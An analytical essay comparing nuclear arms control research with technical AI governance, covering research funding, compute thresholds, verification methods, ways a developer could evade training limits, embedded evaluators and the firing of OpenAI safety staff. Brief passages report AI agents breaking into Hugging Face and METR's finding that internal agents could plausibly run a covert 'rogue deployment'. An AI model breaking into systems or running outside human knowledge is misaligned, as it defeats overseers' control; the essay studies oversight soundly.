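Nobody seems to have measured how the pledge affected the signers' standing as analysts. Gronlund and Wright, at least, kept theirs. In 2000 they co-wrote *Countermeasures*, the report on decoys. One critic attacked its assumption that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build the decoys. A reader could weigh that objection to the analysis without considering the pledge Gronlund and Wright had signed in 1985.

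But signing probably did rule some people out of other work. The American Physical Society's 1987 panel on beam weapons got classified briefings, which the government would hardly have given to people who had sworn off the program. The panel's neutrality did not keep its report out of politics. Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people would almost inevitably interpret such a report politically, whatever its authors intended. Neutrality was still valuable because it gave the panel access to evidence.

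In June 1986, scientists and engineers from government and industrial laboratories took a middle course with *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which said that the administration had given a false impression of nearly unanimous support. Its backers included Robert Wilson of Bell Labs, a Nobel laureate in physics. Such a letter avoids most of Ruina's objection because it corrects the record without asking colleagues to give up a grant.

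### Who chooses the questions

Money can lead researchers to the wrong answer or determine which questions they ask. Other experts can catch a wrong answer if the calculation is public, as a panel of physicists showed when it reviewed Postol's work on the Patriot, but it is much harder for them to notice that a study was never done.

The MacArthur Foundation's treatment of a Cornell project is a fairly clear case of a funder influencing which question researchers study. Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher had been using money from Carnegie to study how to abolish nuclear weapons, and had organized a course in Italy and published a book. When they asked MacArthur in 2015 for money to continue, the staff, by their account, told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "nuclear stability at low numbers."

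The new subject was reasonable, and MacArthur was not telling them what to conclude. Research on low numbers examines how few warheads each side can have before ten hidden ones become dangerous, while research on disarmament examines how to find the ten, or what other countries could do if someone brought them out. If foundations pay only for the first kind, abolition will keep looking impractical, partly because nobody has worked on making it practical. Schelling had criticized the campaign for abolition in 2009, arguing that mutual deterrence was more stable. His idea of stability was now influencing what a foundation would fund, which supports Wilson's argument better than anything about Bethe's consulting fees.

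In 2022, the MacArthur Foundation funded a network to rethink deterrence and chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project, though the project had worked mostly within the usual theories.

The Koch foundations had different politics. Charles and David Koch, who made their money in oil and other industries, disliked big government and saw foreign wars as one of its main causes. Their foundations spent about $25 million on university centers for international security between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from them in 2017. When asked whether he had moral qualms about taking the money, Steven Miller said that if Harvard refused it, it would go to less competent or less scrupulous people.

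Cornell's peace studies institute refused to apply for a grant from the Koch foundations. The foundations had admired Sarah Kreps's research on the cost of American military spending and offered to support more of it, and she suggested seeking a grant for the whole institute. Reppy firmly opposed this, quoting the program's founder, Franklin Long, who used to say that those who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas. Long had been willing to take money from fortunes made in harmful ways, but only after the people who made them had died, and both Koch brothers were still alive. The steering committee agreed with Reppy. Members also worried that the foundations attached political conditions to their gifts, and some had heard that Koch representatives took part in the seminars the foundations paid for.

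Miller's argument makes a weak general rule, since it would justify taking money from anyone. But Cornell's rule has little to do with bias. A dead donor's foundation can still steer research, as MacArthur did long after John MacArthur died. A more useful test would be whether the donor can choose the topic, see drafts or withdraw the money if the results are unwelcome, and whether the university will publish the terms.

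Even those terms would not cover one kind of influence. The Koch foundations approached Kreps because they already liked her work. A donor who supports only scholars it agrees with does not have to change anyone's conclusions. Those scholars get more assistants, conferences and students, and after some years their view looks more common among experts than it otherwise would. Ford and MacArthur had presumably done the same for people who believed in arms control.

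Government funding also raises the problem of neutrality. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Pentagon grant to study air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that insurgents attacked more often and more lethally near places that had been bombed. The grant evidently did not bias his findings. But after one presentation, some listeners who had noticed that the attacks were predictable offered him better data if he would run the analysis in nearly real time to help choose targets, and he declined.

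A center can best protect itself by having several funders with different aims. Reppy and Kelleher went first to Carnegie and then to MacArthur. Now that MacArthur and Stanton have left the field, researchers with an unwelcome question have fewer funders to approach.

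## How technical AI governance joins machine learning and policy

Some AI researchers now do for AI roughly what the physicists at Princeton and MIT did for nuclear weapons, and they call their field technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), the survey that introduced the field, defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI," where governance means the way people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. The survey's 33 authors include Mykel Kochenderfer, the engineer who will soon be science co-director of Stanford's center.

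Policymakers need technical AI governance for much the same reason they needed physicists for arms control. Several governments wanted companies to watermark AI-generated content by hiding a detectable signal in it, before anyone knew whether the signal would survive an attempt to remove it.

Reuel and colleagues don't count work that directly makes AI systems safer as technical AI governance. For example, training a model to refuse to help build a weapon is safety research, while giving an outside auditor a way to confirm that it refuses is technical AI governance. Many of the tools they list are speculative, and they don't claim that all of them can be built.

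### From open problems to measurements

The survey sorts the field by the abilities governments and auditors need: to assess AI systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, keep them secure, turn policy goals into technical requirements, and track changes in the industry. In 2024 these were mostly open problems. By late 2026 leading companies were discussing whether to slow down, and researchers had begun working inside the companies on some of these problems.

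METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of assessment. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing, which the science advisers of the 1960s usually could not do, but readers still can't check METR's conclusions for themselves.

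METR could do this only because it had access, which the survey treats as a separate problem. Outsiders need to examine models and internal data without exposing customers' information or the company's secrets. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such access conflicts with security, since each additional person who can reach a model could leak it.

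In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to verify how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and developing more capable AI. The company would log every job, and AI systems and people would classify the jobs. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. If a tenth of the computing power in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would miss all of it with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent. This assumes that a reader could recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which a dishonest company would try to prevent. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat.

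Monitoring hardware includes locating chips. Suppose a server at a known location sends a coded challenge to a chip and gets the right answer back 10 milliseconds later. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its secret key and moving the key closer to the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

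### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. More operations generally produce a more capable model, and they have to run on physical chips. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the debate over California's AI safety law, SB 53, has centered on a threshold of $10^{26}$.

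Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A good AI chip might perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so reaching the limit would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could get there with 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million.

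If a developer had only 29,000 chips, an inspector could count them and know that the developer could not exceed the limit in less than 100 days. A developer with 500,000 chips could exceed it in about the same time with 6 percent of them while the rest served customers. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could keep the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6 percent, even if the company is trying to cheat. They designed their method for a different purpose. Von Hippel could defend an uncertainty of 1 percent about Soviet plutonium, but an inspector who used Dean and Larsen's method to enforce this limit could miss the entire training run, because the error is as large as the run.

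Chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium. Centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, and a data center can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a model the next. Inspectors can weigh plutonium after it is produced, but an arithmetic operation leaves no trace unless someone records it.

### What inspectors could see

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. A country first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. International inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install surveillance. They also look for secret sites, mostly using tips from national intelligence agencies.

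Inspectors of AI chips could do something similar. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that made advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could track each chip from the factory. Inspectors could visit data centers without any new technology, and they could also check electricity use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 29,000 would draw some 40 megawatts, and infrared cameras could detect its heat.

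Inspectors could not determine from any of this what the chips were computing. A climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors would confuse the two. Cloud companies have more detailed records, including network traffic and how heavily each chip is used. Software trained on records like these has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. The experience of the Patriot missile's designers suggests that AI inspectors should not rely on such results.

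Counting the operations directly would be better. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but they are designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner might be able to alter the readings. Alternatively, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector would then repeat the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and check whether each result matched the copy saved at the end of that interval. Researchers have proposed versions of this method but are still working on one that is both secure and efficient.

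### How a developer could stay below the limit

A developer could secretly break the limit by dividing a run among several cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that used $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, as 58 runs of $10^{22}$. Providers would have to compare their records to notice. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips must keep exchanging results, but newer methods need much less communication; one model's training sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, but it is unclear whether the largest models could be.

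Other methods might not break the rule. A developer can train an existing model a little more, which typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute. It can enlarge a model after training it, or let a finished model use more computing power on each question. It can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. The last method works only if the rule covers only released models. A limit on every training run would also cover the large model, provided inspectors knew it existed.

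### The limit gets out of date

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. They included some of the most advanced models of their time. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount of training compute and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. A treaty that limited training to $10^{26}$ operations would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

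The next day, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three. If so, a model that once took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 87,000 chips for 100 days, would now take 29,000 chips for the same period. Another such improvement would bring this below 10,000. These are an outsider's guesses, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the compute needed is indeed falling.

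The amount of plutonium in a warhead has also fallen, from about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb to the roughly 3 kilograms that the Princeton group assumes for modern weapons. But that took decades, and physics makes large further reductions difficult, while nobody knows of a similar lower limit for training compute.

Governments could lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that a panel of experts should lower it whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. The panel would need to know how much compute each model used, which companies usually keep secret. A panel that relied on public estimates of Claude's training compute in 2026 would probably have set the limit too high.

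Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower the existing thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to $10^{26}$, while Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a regulatory threshold of $10^{25}$. McCandlish said relying on $10^{26}$ alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At the same rental price as before, a run of $10^{25}$ operations would cost about $14 million. A threshold at that level would exempt most university groups but include some fairly small companies, so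 Sacks's objection is reasonable if the obligations are expensive to meet.

One alternative is to limit a result of training instead of an input. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would stop at an agreed loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. A more efficient algorithm would bring a company to that limit sooner, which fixes the main problem with counting operations. But as Kaplan points out, the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a company could keep making its models more capable while staying within the limit. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models to measure the loss.

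### What the verification studies consider feasible

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that Oxford University's AI governance initiative published in 2025, concludes that governments could not verify rules about computation in data centers today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack and colleagues reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers can split training among small data centers, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They doubt that anyone could verify detailed rules for AI in weapons, because armies will not let rivals examine the weapons closely enough.

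Their main proposal partly resembles the Princeton method for confirming that a warhead is genuine. Recording devices in a data center's network would produce a short code for each piece of data passing through. The code would not reveal the data, but nobody could later substitute different data without changing the code. Both countries would build and guard a neutral data center. When a check was due, the developer would send the original data there, and the computers would confirm that it matched the codes and test whether the training had followed the rules. They would report only the result, so the inspecting country would learn whether its rival had complied but not how the rival's model worked.

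Putting the recorders in the network avoids a problem with monitoring chips. A country would not trust a rival's chip without checking it for hidden functions, and nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Network recorders could use simpler chips that the two countries made together or tested. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install such devices in as little as several months, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

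Ansari is more cautious. Of the 20 mechanisms in that study, the ones that could work now are mostly measures such as physical inspections, export controls and cloud companies' records. A treaty would most need secure counters on the chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces the rules, all of which still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough were in use. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case working through the few companies that dominate production today would no longer be enough to enforce a rule.

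The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect new on-chip devices to be slow and difficult. Harack and colleagues therefore favor network recorders, which Ansari does not rate separately. But both studies examine designs and published research, and neither includes a trial in a working data center. The first approach that Harack and colleagues describe uses security features that some chips already have. Ansari reports that those features did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs.

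A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore suggests that inspectors need hardware that shows signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Such hardware would not help if someone had altered the design before the factory made the chips.

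### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the danger, and nobody knows how fast the technology will change.

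Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can show which policies will not work. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan partly because it seemed to lock in the American lead. Some AI proposals would let governments switch off chips remotely, and other countries could object for the same reason, since the United States dominates the supply of advanced chips. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but copying the nuclear inspection system would still require the two problems to be similar.

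Baker makes the best case that nuclear and AI verification are similar enough for the nuclear experience to apply to AI. Companies and governments will resist inspections that might expose secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspecting AI data centers would probably cost no more than nuclear inspections do. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones. Early inspections mostly covered sites that countries had declared, and governments made the system much stronger after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite those inspections. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest systems, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. He concludes that good preparation could make verifying AI agreements about as hard as problems governments have already solved.

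Baker's 2023 argument about secrecy and cost still seems sound, but the argument about gradual improvement is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and governments did not strengthen its inspections until the 1990s. This delay was tolerable because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb was not falling by two-thirds in a year. If Nesov's guess about algorithms is even roughly right, an AI inspection system that starts weak may never catch up. Governments would then have to start with a lower limit than they currently need, which would subject many more companies to inspections.

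### Which skills carry over

A physicist from one of the older centers would recognize much of this work. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days gives an upper bound on secret training, just as von Hippel used krypton-85 to put an upper bound on Soviet plutonium. Someone who had worked on decoys would ask how a developer might disguise a training run as something else. The Princeton work on warheads is good preparation for designing inspections that protect secrets. Harack and colleagues also say that governments must decide how much certainty they need and what they will give up to get it, the question von Hippel and Gaffney argued about in 1989. People who know how governments negotiated nuclear inspections can also help here, and one of the report's authors works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

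Most of the scientific knowledge does not carry over. Reuel and colleagues list the backgrounds that suit each of their problems, which include machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware and software engineering, and mathematics and statistics, but not physics. A nuclear physicist who wanted to check a network recorder would have to learn a new field, as would a machine learning researcher who had never designed hardware. What they learned would also go out of date faster. The rule for calculating blast damage has not changed since 1945, while public estimates of the compute used to train Claude turned out to be wrong within a year.

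AI researchers also have less public evidence to work with. Physicists could estimate Soviet plutonium production from krypton that drifted across borders, but the heat from a data center shows only that its chips are running. To learn what the chips are computing, researchers generally have to ask the company. Technical AI governance experts therefore need to be good at negotiating for access and for the right to publish what they find, a skill that physicists at the university centers often didn't need.

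## Where technical AI governance experts are trained and who pays for them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent institute in London, runs one of the largest training programs in AI governance. Its main fellowship lasts three months, during which fellows carry out a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet potential employers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81 people took part in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, although the director's introduction puts the number at 74. GovAI received 18,000 applications, or about 220 for each place. AI governance therefore has no shortage of applicants, whereas Cornell's arms control program had no doctoral students studying nuclear weapons in 2003.

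Recent GovAI fellows have gone to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to think tanks, and to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. None of the arms control centers seems to have published a comparable figure. But GovAI accepts only one applicant in 220, and people that strong might well have found such jobs without the fellowship. GovAI could test this by using its database of alumni careers to compare fellows with the applicants it most narrowly rejected. It expects about 100 fellows in 2026, so it should have enough people for a useful comparison within about four years.

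Many of GovAI's fellows are not technical experts. They choose their own projects, and GovAI's research covers labor markets and export policy as well as the risks of advanced models. Its 15 research scholars, who stay for a year, are more like Stanford's early science fellows. Some spend part of the year working in Britain's science ministry or the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Stanford's fellows could not do this without leaving.

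Other institutes recruit people who already know about security. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include Yvette Bourcicot, a former Army official who helped write the Pentagon's first rules for governing AI-enabled weapons and represented the United States in UN weapons talks. The Council on Strategic Risks' *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* is part of a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

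GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. MacArthur spent a little over $8 million a year on its whole science and security initiative, or perhaps $15 million in today's money. GovAI's main donors are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It has no university backing, so its jobs depend on continued donations.

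### University programs

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant to Oxford of £4.25 million over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, but not permanent posts, at the initiative that published Harack and Trager's study of verification. A doctoral student who started this autumn could still be writing a thesis when the grant runs out in 2029. Oxford may well continue the program with other money, but Cornell's unpaid $30,000 a year is a good reason to get such a commitment in writing and check regularly that it is being kept.

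The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brings different kinds of experts together. One of its directors, Robert Trager, is a political scientist who also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* lists a statistician at the University of Toronto, a specialist in testing AI models at the RAND Corporation, a former banker, and a science diplomat with 25 years' experience of large research projects, among others. Several have jobs elsewhere, so how much they learn from one another probably depends on how often they work on the same problem.

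Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban differed only on how many inspections each country would allow per year. The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted at least seven. A seismologist could estimate how many suspicious tremors inspectors would need to visit, and a diplomat could guess how many visits Moscow would tolerate. Only someone who understood both could judge whether a deal at five was worth having. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar question about how many training runs to recheck.

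Stanford's arms control center, CISAC, has moved into AI quickly. For 2026–27, it first offered five fellowships, none of them on AI, with a December 2025 deadline. It then reopened the competition solely for two AI fellowships, with a June 2026 deadline. For 2027–28, it lists eight fellowships, three of them on AI, covering its geopolitics, its effect on strategic stability, and the laws of armed conflict. A political scientist or a lawyer could win any of these without being able to train a model. Stanford's separate AI institute, HAI, has also announced research grants in this area in *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026).

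CISAC now gives its fellows much more structure than Arseny Berezin found in 1989. They must meet a faculty mentor every month, finish an article or several chapters, write for a newspaper, and prepare a document for a mock congressional hearing or White House meeting. These duties are good training in policy, but none requires an engineer and a political scientist to produce something together, even though CISAC expects fellows to collaborate.

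In a 2025 job notice, *Postdoctoral Research Associate*, Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security lists AI among its subjects and asks for a recent PhD in a field such as physics, engineering or computer science. The job lasts a year, with a possible second, and pays $65,000 to $72,000. A physicist who wants to study warheads has few better-paid alternatives outside the weapons laboratories, but a computer scientist who can test AI models could probably earn several times as much at an AI company. Princeton will therefore mostly attract computer scientists who care a lot about independence or nuclear weapons.

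In April 2026, the center for nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students for only two days to look for lessons for AI in data on past treaties. One resulting paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.69. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues attribute to politics. They expect governments to accept reporting rules for AI more readily than deep inspections.

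That conclusion is plausible, but the scores are a weak basis for it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 18.82, while the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's stations at any time, scored 17.35. Someone who had worked on either treaty would have noticed that this ranking looks wrong. Two days is long enough to interest people in a subject and introduce them to possible colleagues, but usually too short to find the mistakes in a new measure.

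### Who gets to examine the models

Universities can hire computer scientists but cannot give them access to models that companies keep internal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is a serious limitation. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model shortly before its public release. By then, the model may already have done harm inside the company. Testing the finished model also could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living and wants access to internal models, but its argument is sound.

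The outsiders with the best access to AI companies' models tend to work for evaluators such as Apollo and METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning in early 2026. The main finding, which a fellow at Stanford or Princeton could not have established from public evidence, is summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which they would run without human knowledge.

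METR had to give up some control over publication in return for access. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's own summary, the companies could decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. Its October study at Anthropic went deeper but was much more heavily redacted. Outsiders who see more usually have more to keep secret, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

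Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team is getting "employee-like access," and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may find it hard to avoid operational dependence completely, because companies have given it free use of the models it relies on for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to use the model it is evaluating, but it could pay for the AI it uses in its other work.

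OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised similar access on September 12, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, apparently including METR. One of the other assessors gets only six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo employees will spend four months at OpenAI, with limits on what they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about the published terms, since a four-month pilot with restricted access is not ongoing and doesn't match the access an employee would have. However, Apollo did win the right to tell the public what limits OpenAI put on its work.

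### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see more than any evaluator, but they have much less protection than a tenured professor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

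OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it had investigated and found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It has not said publicly what the violations were.

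In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about the company's Astra model and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported the problem within minutes.

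Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has offered no checkable details and the researchers are defending their reputations. Wang's explanation does not involve METR. METR had already published its findings in August, so the dismissals did not suppress them. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the November agreements suggest it has not.

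But even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, the case exposed a problem. The researchers say the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was taking part in it. If so, he could not reliably know which conversation with an evaluator might get him fired. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help both the company and its staff.

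eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes an earlier dispute over publishing. After a researcher named Cunningham left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told colleagues that the company was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world." OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on economics. Kwon's point is reasonable for a company, but it is also why a company is a poor place to train people who may need to criticize it. When von Hippel's critical writing became unwelcome at Argonne, he could eventually move to Princeton and keep studying the same subject from public evidence, whereas a researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its models.

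### Proposals to bring the two groups together

In 2026, people from AI research and arms control argued that the two fields should work together. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point to the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has an equivalent measurement that would show whether an AI model is dangerous, and people who understand how models work are the most likely to invent one.

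Fujimoto and Benz also make a weaker argument. In simulated crises, language models acting as national leaders sometimes escalated to nuclear war, and they conclude that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if governments relied on such models. But inspectors counted missiles and never had to predict what a leader would do in a crisis. An AI adviser that recommended a launch would be a very serious danger, yet inspectors could still check a limit on warheads.

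Their proposal to limit computing power only for military AI has a similar gap. It is meant to spare civilian research, but they note that defense contractors are forming partnerships with the leading AI companies. If an army uses a model that a company trained for general use, there may be no separate military training run to limit. An experienced arms controller would probably have raised this early, which is a good reason for AI researchers to share the lead with arms control experts.

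Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who specialize in nuclear and biological weapons, want arms control experts to engage AI companies before a technology is in wide use. Potter directs the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and Herzog is an associate of Harvard's Managing the Atom project. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the three argue that restraint becomes much harder once a company has released a model or military planners depend on it. The history of multiple warheads, which SALT I did not limit, supports this argument. They also report that AI companies have begun hiring people to think about security but are competing for few qualified candidates.

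The center held its first conference at Asilomar, in California, on April 8 and 9, with more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies. The conference produced seven principles. One of them, that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, is specific enough to debate, but "AI must protect human survival" is too vague for engineers to implement. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed continuing the meetings, and the next is planned for April 2027.

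Shaw and colleagues take the Pugwash conferences as their model. Pugwash is a good precedent for building trust between people who rarely meet, but most of its American scientists had university jobs to go back to. An AI company employee who speaks too freely at Asilomar may lose their job. The organizers should therefore invite many people who don't work for AI companies, and there will be few of them unless someone pays for their training. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an earlier effort by Perry World House and RAND, relied on commissioned papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security.

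Even a government that wants no AI arms control treaty needs people who can estimate what its rival has built and check what its own companies claim, just as the Pentagon needed to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union had. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a country's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. If they are right, the leading country would lose more from a treaty than it gained.

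### Whether universities are too slow

The best argument against training these people at universities is that it takes too long. A student who began a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2021 started before ChatGPT existed and finished this year. Getting tenure might take another six years. GovAI more than doubled its fellowship in one year, while MIT's security program has averaged fewer than three PhDs a year since 1976. If important decisions about AI are only a few years away, most people who start a doctorate now will finish too late to influence them.

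Short fellowships work best for people who already know either chip design or diplomacy well. A chip engineer can learn in three months how export controls work and which officials enforce them. But a beginner can't learn both subjects in that time, and a summer is probably too short for anyone to invent a secure way to verify a training run. Princeton's postdocs typically needed two years or more with senior researchers, and the program's warhead verification method is still unfinished.

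Government teams have other advantages. Their staff do not have to raise money, and companies that hope to avoid regulation have a strong reason to give them access. Three months at GovAI followed by a few years at Britain's AI Security Institute may be the quickest way to train someone to understand both the models and the government. However, officials usually need permission to publish, and a government can change a team's purpose or close it, as Nixon closed his science advisory committee.

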